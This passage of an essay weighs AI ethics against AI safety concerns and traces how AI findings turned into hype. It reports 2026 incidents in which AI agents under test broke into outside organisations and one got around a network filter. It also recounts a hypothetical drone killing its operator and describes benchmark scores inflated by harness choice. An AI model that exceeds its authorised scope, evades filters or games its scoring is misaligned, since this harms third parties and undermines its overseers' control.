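The proof does not settle whether the groups really reoffend at different rates. The journalists measured reoffending by new arrests, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the data exaggerate the difference. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had also made an error in building the data set, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorted the last row of the table but had little effect on the first two, so the main finding still held.

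### Faces and language

Software can also be accurate on average and still fail one group badly. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and used them to test three companies' programs for classifying faces as male or female. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

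The pictures were official portraits, which should have been easy. Nobody had dealt with the problem, probably in part because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two data sets researchers used for testing. A program could fail on most darker faces and still do well on those tests.

A follow-up in 2019 found that the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Few warnings about AI have led to such quick and measurable improvement. But some critics were still not satisfied, because more accurate face analysis also makes surveillance easier.

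Timnit Gebru later helped lead a team on AI ethics at Google. In 2021 she, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about language models. They argued that these models string words together according to statistical patterns, "without any reference to meaning". They also warned about the energy used in training, text collections too large to document, and readers who would mistake fluent writing for understanding, as people had with ELIZA.

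Google had told its employees to withdraw the paper or remove their names from it. Gebru left in December 2020 during the dispute. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. The parrot comparison now looks like a poor guide to what language models can do, but the paper's warnings about energy, data and misplaced trust don't depend on it.

### The charge of distraction

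In October 2016, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in hospitals and courtrooms. They added that researchers had no agreed way to assess these systems' effects on people over time. They were right that such research was scarce. When ProPublica looked for earlier American studies of racial bias in risk scores that year, an expert told its journalists that the data did not exist.

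The argument became more bitter in 2023. The letter calling for a pause in AI training cited the stochastic parrots paper, and the researchers who wrote it replied that the letter ignored harms that were already happening. In June, *Nature*'s editors called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and examines. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords also said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

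Concern about distant harms could plausibly distract from immediate ones. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports interviews from 2022 in which one expert said that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. Some immediate harms are harder to explain, such as a biased risk score, which takes several paragraphs of arithmetic.

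Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in 2024, in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a key moral priority). They traced these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that the same ideas drive companies to build AI that can do everything. They also made a separate engineering argument that people can test a machine with one defined purpose but cannot thoroughly test one that is supposed to do anything.

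The history explains where some of the ideas came from, but not whether they are true. But Gebru and Torres do identify a more direct effect than distraction. Fear of what others might do with powerful AI was part of why Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, and OpenAI is now one of the companies racing to build it. Yudkowsky, however, belongs to several of the same movements and wants that race banned.

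*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as one of five "decoys" that keep critics from noticing how a few companies and investors are gaining wealth and power. It also includes debates about whether models are biased among the technical details that occupy critics, so by its reasoning some research on bias could be a distraction too. The idea is hard to test if almost any criticism of AI can count as a decoy. Vertesi and colleagues want people to examine questions such as who finances data centres and who owns the chips instead, and these are much easier to check.

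### Do the worries have the same cause?

The most common reply is that both kinds of harm come from systems whose goals and effects people control poorly. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that work on one could therefore help with the other. A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone added that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" make researchers seem more divided than they are.

A 2019 study of American hospitals by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues supports this reply. It examined a program that helped choose patients for extra care. The program's designers wanted to find the sickest people but trained it to predict medical costs, which are easier to measure. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from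 17.7% to 46.5%. The program harmed real people by pursuing a substitute goal, the same fault that Wiener and Bostrom had imagined in a war machine and a paperclip factory.

But problems with the same cause can need different remedies. The hospital program did not resist correction, so its designers only had to choose a better measure. A program can also be unjust while doing exactly what its owner intends, for example if a landlord uses one to keep certain people out.

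Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares two American documents that used the word "safe" differently. The White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included protection from discrimination. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 mainly aimed to prevent mass casualties and very large financial losses. Wang points out that a model could meet either standard and fail the other. Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, made a similar point around the time of the Bletchley summit. She asked if it isn't "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit pictures.

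### What people notice

The claim that concern about distant AI risks distracts from immediate harms is several claims, about the public, money, law and research, and each needs its own evidence. The best evidence on the public comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British.

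One group read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were, or how serious they would be.

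If reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have been less worried about these harms than the control group. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
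| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the charge. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. Without the correction, they could have expected three or four false positives among the 69 hypotheses they had registered in advance. Of the other differences, only the first remained significant after the correction. In every group of the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

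The experiments are more limited than the paper's title suggests. Participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, while the charge concerns years of coverage. By 2024 most of them, including those in the control group, had probably already heard warnings about extinction. Participants could also give two harms eight out of ten each, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time to divide between them.

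*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far in treating the result as proof that the claim "simply is not true". Emma Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Some campaigners think attention to immediate harms could even help people who fear extinction win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the threat to their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages are about lost jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a reason to find out which messages work, but also a stake in the conclusion.

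### Money and law

People who study present harms have not obviously lost grant funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, less than three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. The foundation also gave Gebru's research institute more per year than before.

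Larger sums followed in November 2023, when ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest, and in October 2025, when a similar group promised $500 million over five years. The second pledge comes to about $100 million a year, roughly comparable with Coefficient Giving's grants for work on advanced AI.

These figures cannot show what the foundations would have given if nobody had talked about extinction. The foundations might have given more, or they might have been less interested in AI. But the two kinds of work mostly have different donors, and Ford was never likely to fund MIRI. Competition is more likely inside a single organisation with a fixed budget and staff.

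In Britain, for example, three of the four discussions of risk at the 2023 Bletchley summit were mainly about misuse, loss of control and unpredictable advances, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies were already dealing with bias, which was partly true but would not have reassured anyone who thought those bodies too weak. In February 2025 the country's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

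The evidence from laws is more mixed. Wang notes that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 ranged from civil rights and jobs to biological weapons. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but within about a month he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, several of them against fake pictures and recordings. The European Union began applying its rules for makers of general-purpose models on time in August 2025 but postponed those for high-risk uses such as hiring software. That order fits the charge that distant harms draw attention away from immediate ones, though the official reasons for the delay were missing technical standards and the burden on companies.

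In the United States, the change of government set back efforts against both immediate and distant harms far more than those efforts had set back each other. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, ending both the federal plans to address discrimination and the requirement to report safety tests of powerful models.

### Two literatures

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they added papers from 35 laboratories and other authors to an existing collection. They measured how similar the titles and abstracts were, and one researcher sorted every paper by the risks and remedies it discussed.

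Ethics and safety researchers study several of the same problems, despite their disputes. Both study how to explain a model's decisions, but ethics researchers may want to help someone challenge a loan refusal, while safety researchers may want to find a fault before the system acts. Both also study unreliable tests, hidden training data and weak regulation. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers study how to monitor a model's written reasoning, a topic absent from the ethics papers.

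Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the fields had become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers had moved closer to ethics papers. If concern about superintelligence were crowding out attention to present harms, ethics papers would more likely have moved toward safety papers. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that AI writing tools may also be making all papers sound alike, and they did not study funding.

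Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics have mixed much less than their subjects have. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. Much of the contact could disappear if a few of the researchers behind those papers changed jobs.

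Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, which doesn't suggest that either field has crowded out the other. But because the fields work separately, each can spend years on a problem the other has already solved.

People have tried to bring the two sides together, for example through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers can attend the same conference and still talk past each other. They recommend starting with problems both sides already study and stating disagreements openly. This seems more promising than asking everyone to agree on the chance of extinction, although others must still make the hardest choices about priorities.

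### When agents under test got out

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents entered real organisations' systems without permission.

The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), published by OpenAI, dated the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July. After a short investigation of its own, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

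METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This looks like the old problem of a substitute goal, since the agents pursued whatever might affect the measurement instead of the skill OpenAI wanted to measure.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that three of Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations in tests dating back to April. Anthropic said it had set up the tests incorrectly.

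Later tests produced anecdotes and also measured how often models went beyond their assignments. In September 2026, The Next Web's article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported on simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute. With its safety filters for hacking switched off, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. These figures come from one simulated situation, and the released version of Astra has filters that the tested one lacked. Still, researchers can now repeat such a test on each new model to see whether the rate rises.

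Because of these events, part of the worry about loss of control is now an immediate concern. The agents entered the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part in any test, and at least one company did not learn what its agents had done until a week later. Researchers on both sides of the dispute can ask for the same remedies, such as records that outsiders can inspect and clear rules on who pays for the damage. Ethics researchers have been asking for such remedies since long before any agent attacked a company.

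We can learn much less about superintelligence from these incidents. Several took place while companies were testing how well their agents could hack, so the agents had the skills and the task from the start. At Anthropic, poor preparation also gave them access to real targets. No agent had to outwit humanity, and none of the reports describes an intelligence explosion or a plan to take power. Wiener's 1960 argument fits these cases better than Good's 1965 argument, because the agents worked faster than the people supervising them, and people worked out what had happened only after the damage was done.

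## How real findings became hype for and against AI

Hype about AI often begins with a result that is true under certain conditions. Suppose researchers write that a program found 95% of the tumours in scans from one hospital. A press officer shortens this to "AI detects 95% of tumours", and a headline writer turns it into "AI beats doctors". The headline suits both the company that sells the program and a campaigner who wants to protect doctors' jobs. A year later, someone tests the program on another hospital's scans and it does much worse, but fewer people read about that.

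Frey and Osborne's 47% became a forecast of lost jobs in much this way, and a newspaper dropped the "may" from the account of the Kargu-2 drone in Libya. Writers easily lose such conditions in this field because "AI" covers so many different things. Brooks, in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, repeats a comparison by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who imagined a language whose only word for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines was "vehicle". Almost anything its speakers said about vehicles would be false of most of them.

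It is harder to prove that corrections travel less far than the original claims. In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral compared true and false stories on Twitter and found that people were 70% more likely to retweet the false ones. This evidence is related, but the study did not compare stories with their corrections.

### A machine that told left from right

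On 7 July 1958, the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. He had not built the machine yet, so an IBM computer simulated it. Researchers fed in cards with a square marked on either the left or the right, and after about 50 tries the program had learned to tell them apart.

*The New York Times* wrote the next day that the Navy expected such a machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt contributed to the hype by suggesting that perceptrons might explore other planets. He hoped to build the first one within a year for about $100,000, so he and the Navy both stood to gain from an enthusiastic article. He later complained that the press had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

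A perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. After a mistake, it adjusts the weights. Rosenblatt and others proved that this procedure always finds weights that give the right answers, if such weights exist.

For some very simple tasks they don't. Imagine two lamps, and a perceptron that should answer yes when exactly one is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. It needs

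- 0 ≤ θ, to answer no when both lamps are off
- w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, to answer yes when either one is on alone
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, to answer no when both are on.

The middle line implies that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the last line can't also hold. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved many limits of this kind in *Perceptrons* (1969).

Minsky and Papert's proofs applied only to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. A second layer solves the lamp problem easily. One unit can detect whether at least one lamp is on, another can detect whether both are on, and a final unit can activate only when the first is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert knew this, though they guessed that research on more layers would lead nowhere. Many readers overlooked the one-layer condition and concluded that neural networks as such were a dead end. Funders largely ignored neural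 networks for more than a decade, partly for this reason and partly because computers were slow and there was no well-known way to train several layers.

The Navy had shown a program that could tell left from right. *The New York Times* was more wrong about that demonstration than about what would eventually be possible, since neural networks can now talk, see and write.

### A text generator under lock and key

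In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could extend a few lines of text into several fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news in bulk. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

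*The Guardian* kept some of the doubt in its headline, which said the model "may be too dangerous to release". The British newspaper *Metro* went further, calling it "so powerful it must be kept locked up".

The correction took nine months. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. That August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy, which they said anyone could make with about $50,000 worth of computing. In November OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People surveyed by Cornell University researchers rated the credibility of the full model's texts at 6.91 out of 10, not dramatically higher than the 6.07 they gave the May version.

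The delay was arguably prudent, because nobody can take back a model once strangers have copied it, and waiting a few months does little harm. OpenAI used the time to study misuse and to build a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's texts. The absence of misuse doesn't show that the fear was silly, since later, better models did produce fake text and pictures on a large scale.

But the delay was also good publicity. Journalists could try the full model before most researchers could check the claims about it. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm the next month and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. The two readings are compatible, because people can sincerely worry about a product and also notice that the worry makes it famous. *Metro*'s version fits neither reading, since OpenAI had said only that it was unsure.

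### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that hunted anti-aircraft missiles, with a human operator approving each strike. Verdict reported him as saying that the operator sometimes said no, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which organised the conference, called this "one simulated test" in its summary. The programmer Simon Willison copied that passage onto his blog on 1 June (Willison (2023)).

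Vice reported that evening that a drone had gone rogue in a simulated test. According to Channel 4, the article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. Fox News added in its headline that the drone had then destroyed a control tower.

Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reported that the Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reported that by 2 June the society had added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke". He had been describing a thought experiment, so this story, unlike the perceptron one, was not based on a real finding.

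The Air Force had an obvious reason to deny the story, but the story also has a logical flaw. If the drone needed the operator's approval to strike, killing her would only prevent it from getting that approval. Killing her would help only if the designers had treated silence as permission and had included the operator in the simulation as something the drone could shoot.

IEEE Spectrum quotes Hamilton's later explanation that nobody needed to run the experiment to see "that this is a plausible outcome". He had a point, since removing an obstacle can help a machine that scores its actions only by targets destroyed, just as it can help Omohundro's chess robot. The story illustrates that argument fairly well, but it adds no evidence that a real drone would behave this way.

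Reuters noted in *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023) that people kept sharing the original version after the clarification. The military news site Sandboxx thought the correction did little to stop the first story from attracting readers. That is an impression rather than a measurement, and several large outlets had corrected the story within days.

### Two scores for one model

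ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, which created the games, published two scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same model was tested with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use.

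The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long sessions. The table shows some of the results and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
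| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and included a table listing its score as 99.9%, next to 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

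OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the industry had entered the "AGI era", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" and mentioned 400,000 more of his company's chips. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

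The correction was available on launch day, when *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) put the lower figure first. The Next Web left the condition out of its launch coverage, including *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, and later admitted the omission.

But the headline of The Next Web's correction exaggerates in the other direction. The harness let the model keep its own train of thought, which customers' software can also do, but it didn't solve the games. ARC Prize therefore uses the Standard score to compare models and the adapter score to show what this model can do with the memory its makers designed for it. The Next Web adds that an older rival, Claude Opus 5, went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. So the 99.9% score is good evidence that Astra can win these games,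 but not that it is far ahead of other models.

Some of OpenAI's other figures changed within hours of the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the published rate of hallucinations (confident false statements) for Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. A draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the final figure was 99.9%. ARC Prize's table lists both scores, at different levels of reasoning effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the higher one. OpenAI told Forlini that results on most such tests vary by a few percentage points and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate.

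Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, wondered about "benchmaxxing", which means repeating a test under different conditions to get a higher score. Even honest repetition can raise a score. If a model's true score is 60% and single runs typically differ from it by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the best of five runs will average about 62.3%. The changes did not all favor OpenAI, since two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test also rose. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which works on such tests, told Forlini that late changes are normal, but he wanted companies to explain them.

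Even without the changes, OpenAI's opening claim that Astra was "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" went beyond the evidence in the announcement. In OpenAI's own table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on a general index of ability, with 65.7 to Astra's 61.2. To support "aligned", OpenAI cited a hacking test in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while Sol did so 48% of the time. But Sol did better than Astra in the British government's simulations later that month.

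### One explosion, two futures

I. J. Good's argument about machines that design machines became hype both for and against AI. His hopeful conclusion depended on the machine being docile enough to help people control it. Ray Kurzweil's readers could assume that this condition would be met, while Eliezer Yudkowsky's readers could assume that there was no hope of meeting it.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence when he wrote. Before then, tiny robots in the blood would cure diseases and reverse ageing, and machines that assembled goods from molecules would make most things very cheap. He relied on Good's feedback loop and on a century of exponential growth in the amount of computing a dollar could buy.

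Forecasts like this depend heavily on the rate of growth. Over thirty years, computing power grows by a factor of about a billion (2³⁰) if it doubles every year, but only about 33,000 (2¹⁵) if it doubles every two years. Turning that power into better thinking also requires programs, which hardware growth alone doesn't provide.

Kurzweil expected people to merge with the machines, which would address the problem of control because the superintelligence would be partly human. Yudkowsky expected a separate machine with goals that nobody had intended. Whether the result is endless abundance or extinction therefore depends mostly on the machines' goals. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't establish what those goals would be, so accepting it doesn't justify either prediction.

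Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both held more qualified views than their reputations suggest. Kurzweil devoted a long chapter to dangers and admitted that no strategy against hostile superintelligence was certain to work. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence with the right goals could do enormous good. But these qualified views were less useful to them, because Kurzweil had co-founded a company that sold supplements to people who hoped to live long enough to benefit from the advances he predicted, and Yudkowsky's institute depended on donors who feared catastrophe.

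Kurzweil's forecasts have a mixed record. In 1999 he expected that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the brain's calculating power, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second. Graphics chips at about that price in 2019 were at least a hundred times slower. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass Turing's test by 2029. That bet looks much less rash now than it would have to many researchers at the time.

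### Criticism that believes the brochure

Critics can spread a company's claims as effectively as fans do. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Critics who do this accept what a company says its product can do, then describe the harm that would follow.

In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the term with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. In Doctorow's example, Mark Zuckerberg wants investors to believe that Meta is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta has built a "mind-control ray" is repeating his sales pitch. Vice applied the idea to AI, joking that people predict a technology will ruin us "when they're selling something".

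One way to recognise criti-hype is to ask whether the criticism would still hold if the product didn't work. Someone might object to a hiring program because it can read an applicant's character from her face. If it can't, that objection fails, and a better one is that employers are rejecting people on the basis of nonsense. Weizenbaum's criticism of ELIZA passes this test because he knew how little the program understood.

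The label "criti-hype" is easy to misuse. Accepting a seller's claim is a mistake only if the claim is false. In 2023, a person who believed that AI agents might soon break into companies could have looked like a victim of marketing, but three years later agents did break in. Using the label is no substitute for checking what the system does. The label also doesn't fit people who worried about superintelligence before anyone had such a system to sell.

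Vinsel later also criticised how researchers choose their topics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his 2024 argument that academics who say they care about technology's harms often study fashionable inventions that hardly anyone uses, instead of whatever is hurting people now. He is right that this leaves gaps, but researchers who wait for widespread harm run into the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is hard to change by the time its harms are clear.

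Vertesi and colleagues describe how, in 2023, entrepreneurs, academics and civil society groups had to present their work as either advancing AI or criticising it to get funding. Either way, applicants had a reason to say that AI was extremely important.

### Are the companies' warnings marketing?

The same suspicion applies more strongly to companies that warn about their own products, because the warning makes the product sound powerful and the company sound trustworthy. Transformer calls this "safety-washing". Tobacco companies denied that cigarettes were dangerous, whereas AI companies say that their models might be catastrophic and that responsible people must therefore build them before irresponsible people do.

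AI companies may have adopted the warning about AI risk because it was useful to them, but they didn't invent it. Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good all wrote about the risk long before any AI company existed, and Yudkowsky wanted to stop the work that OpenAI and Anthropic now do.

It also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell agree. Hinton quit Google before signing the 2023 statement on extinction, and Russell and Bengio are university professors. Such people may enjoy the attention or receive grants for safety research, so they aren't perfectly disinterested. But joining a company and praising its models would have been easier, and probably would have made them more money.

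The companies' own conduct is more ambiguous. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff there faced "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. If frightening people were simply good for sales, those departments should have welcomed such papers. They might still like talk of a distant catastrophe, because it makes the product seem powerful, and dislike evidence of a present fault, because it suggests the product is badly made. This is a more plausible version of the charge that companies use fear as marketing, and the events of 2026 partly test it.

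After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

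On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

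These decisions count against the idea that the warnings are only marketing. Pauses slow the companies down in a race they are spending enormous sums to win. "It does things we told it not to" describes a fault that few customers want in a program that handles their files. OpenAI had already disclosed an unflattering test result at Astra's launch: the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's.

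The pauses are weaker evidence of self-sacrifice. OpenAI's first pause followed an attack on another company, and any firm's lawyers would want to prevent another. Most of the pauses with a known length lasted only weeks. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). OpenAI's leaders had called for regulation in 2023 but opposed California's SB 1047 the next year.

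The companies therefore seem to believe at least some of what they say, and to consider their business interests when deciding when and how to say it. Even a purely commercial motive wouldn't make a warning false, so people still need to check the evidence for it.

### Dismissals that failed and dismissals that held

Claims that AI is useless, or that its dangers are absurd, can also go beyond the evidence. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared worrying about killer robots with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a reply that has held up better. Nobody was moving billions of people to Mars, but companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI, so a fairer comparison would be a plan to move humanity there without considering what people would breathe.

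The computer scientist Michael Littman said that designing safeguards for general AI was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He was partly right, since some early safety work assumed kinds of machine that nobody built. But researchers can now test safeguards on language models and agents, so his objection is much weaker.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy usefully distinguish people who deny any danger from those who accept some danger but doubt its extent. They then sort the doubts "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the doubts are mistaken. A sceptic who says superintelligence is decades away may be wrong about the date without reasoning badly.

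Several sceptical forecasts failed surprisingly fast. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. In January 2022 Yann LeCun argued that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that pushing a table moves an object on it. Models could answer such questions within about a year.

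More recently, the mathematician Terence Tao said the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test launched in November 2024, would probably be beyond AI for "several years at least". In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 97.6% on a harder tier that the test's makers had added later. The creators of ARC-AGI-3 had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could win. But about six months after ARC Prize launched the test, Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of the levels.

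Other sceptics were right, at least about the period they were discussing. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than radiologists. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year, and none were. Brooks mentions social scientists who studied how to help truck drivers displaced by self-driving trucks, but the trucks did not appear within the predicted time. Driverless trucks began commercial runs in Texas soon after he wrote, so the forecast may have been wrong only about the date.

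The failed dismissals here were mostly about well-defined tasks with a score, and the successful ones about how soon machines would replace people at work. That makes sense, because developers can practise on a game or a set of questions millions of times, while replacing a radiologist also involves hospitals, patients, insurers and the parts of the job other than reading scans. These forecasts were hand-picked, so they can't show how often sceptics are right. Doubts about AGI have survived so far. After Astra's launch, ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

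### What researchers thought of the public's view

AAAI, whose panel had met at Asilomar in 2009, surveyed researchers about hype for a report it published in March 2025. The survey had 475 respondents (Smith, 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*). According to the chapter on hype, which Rodney Brooks led, 79% disagreed that the public perception of AI matched reality, 32% of them strongly.

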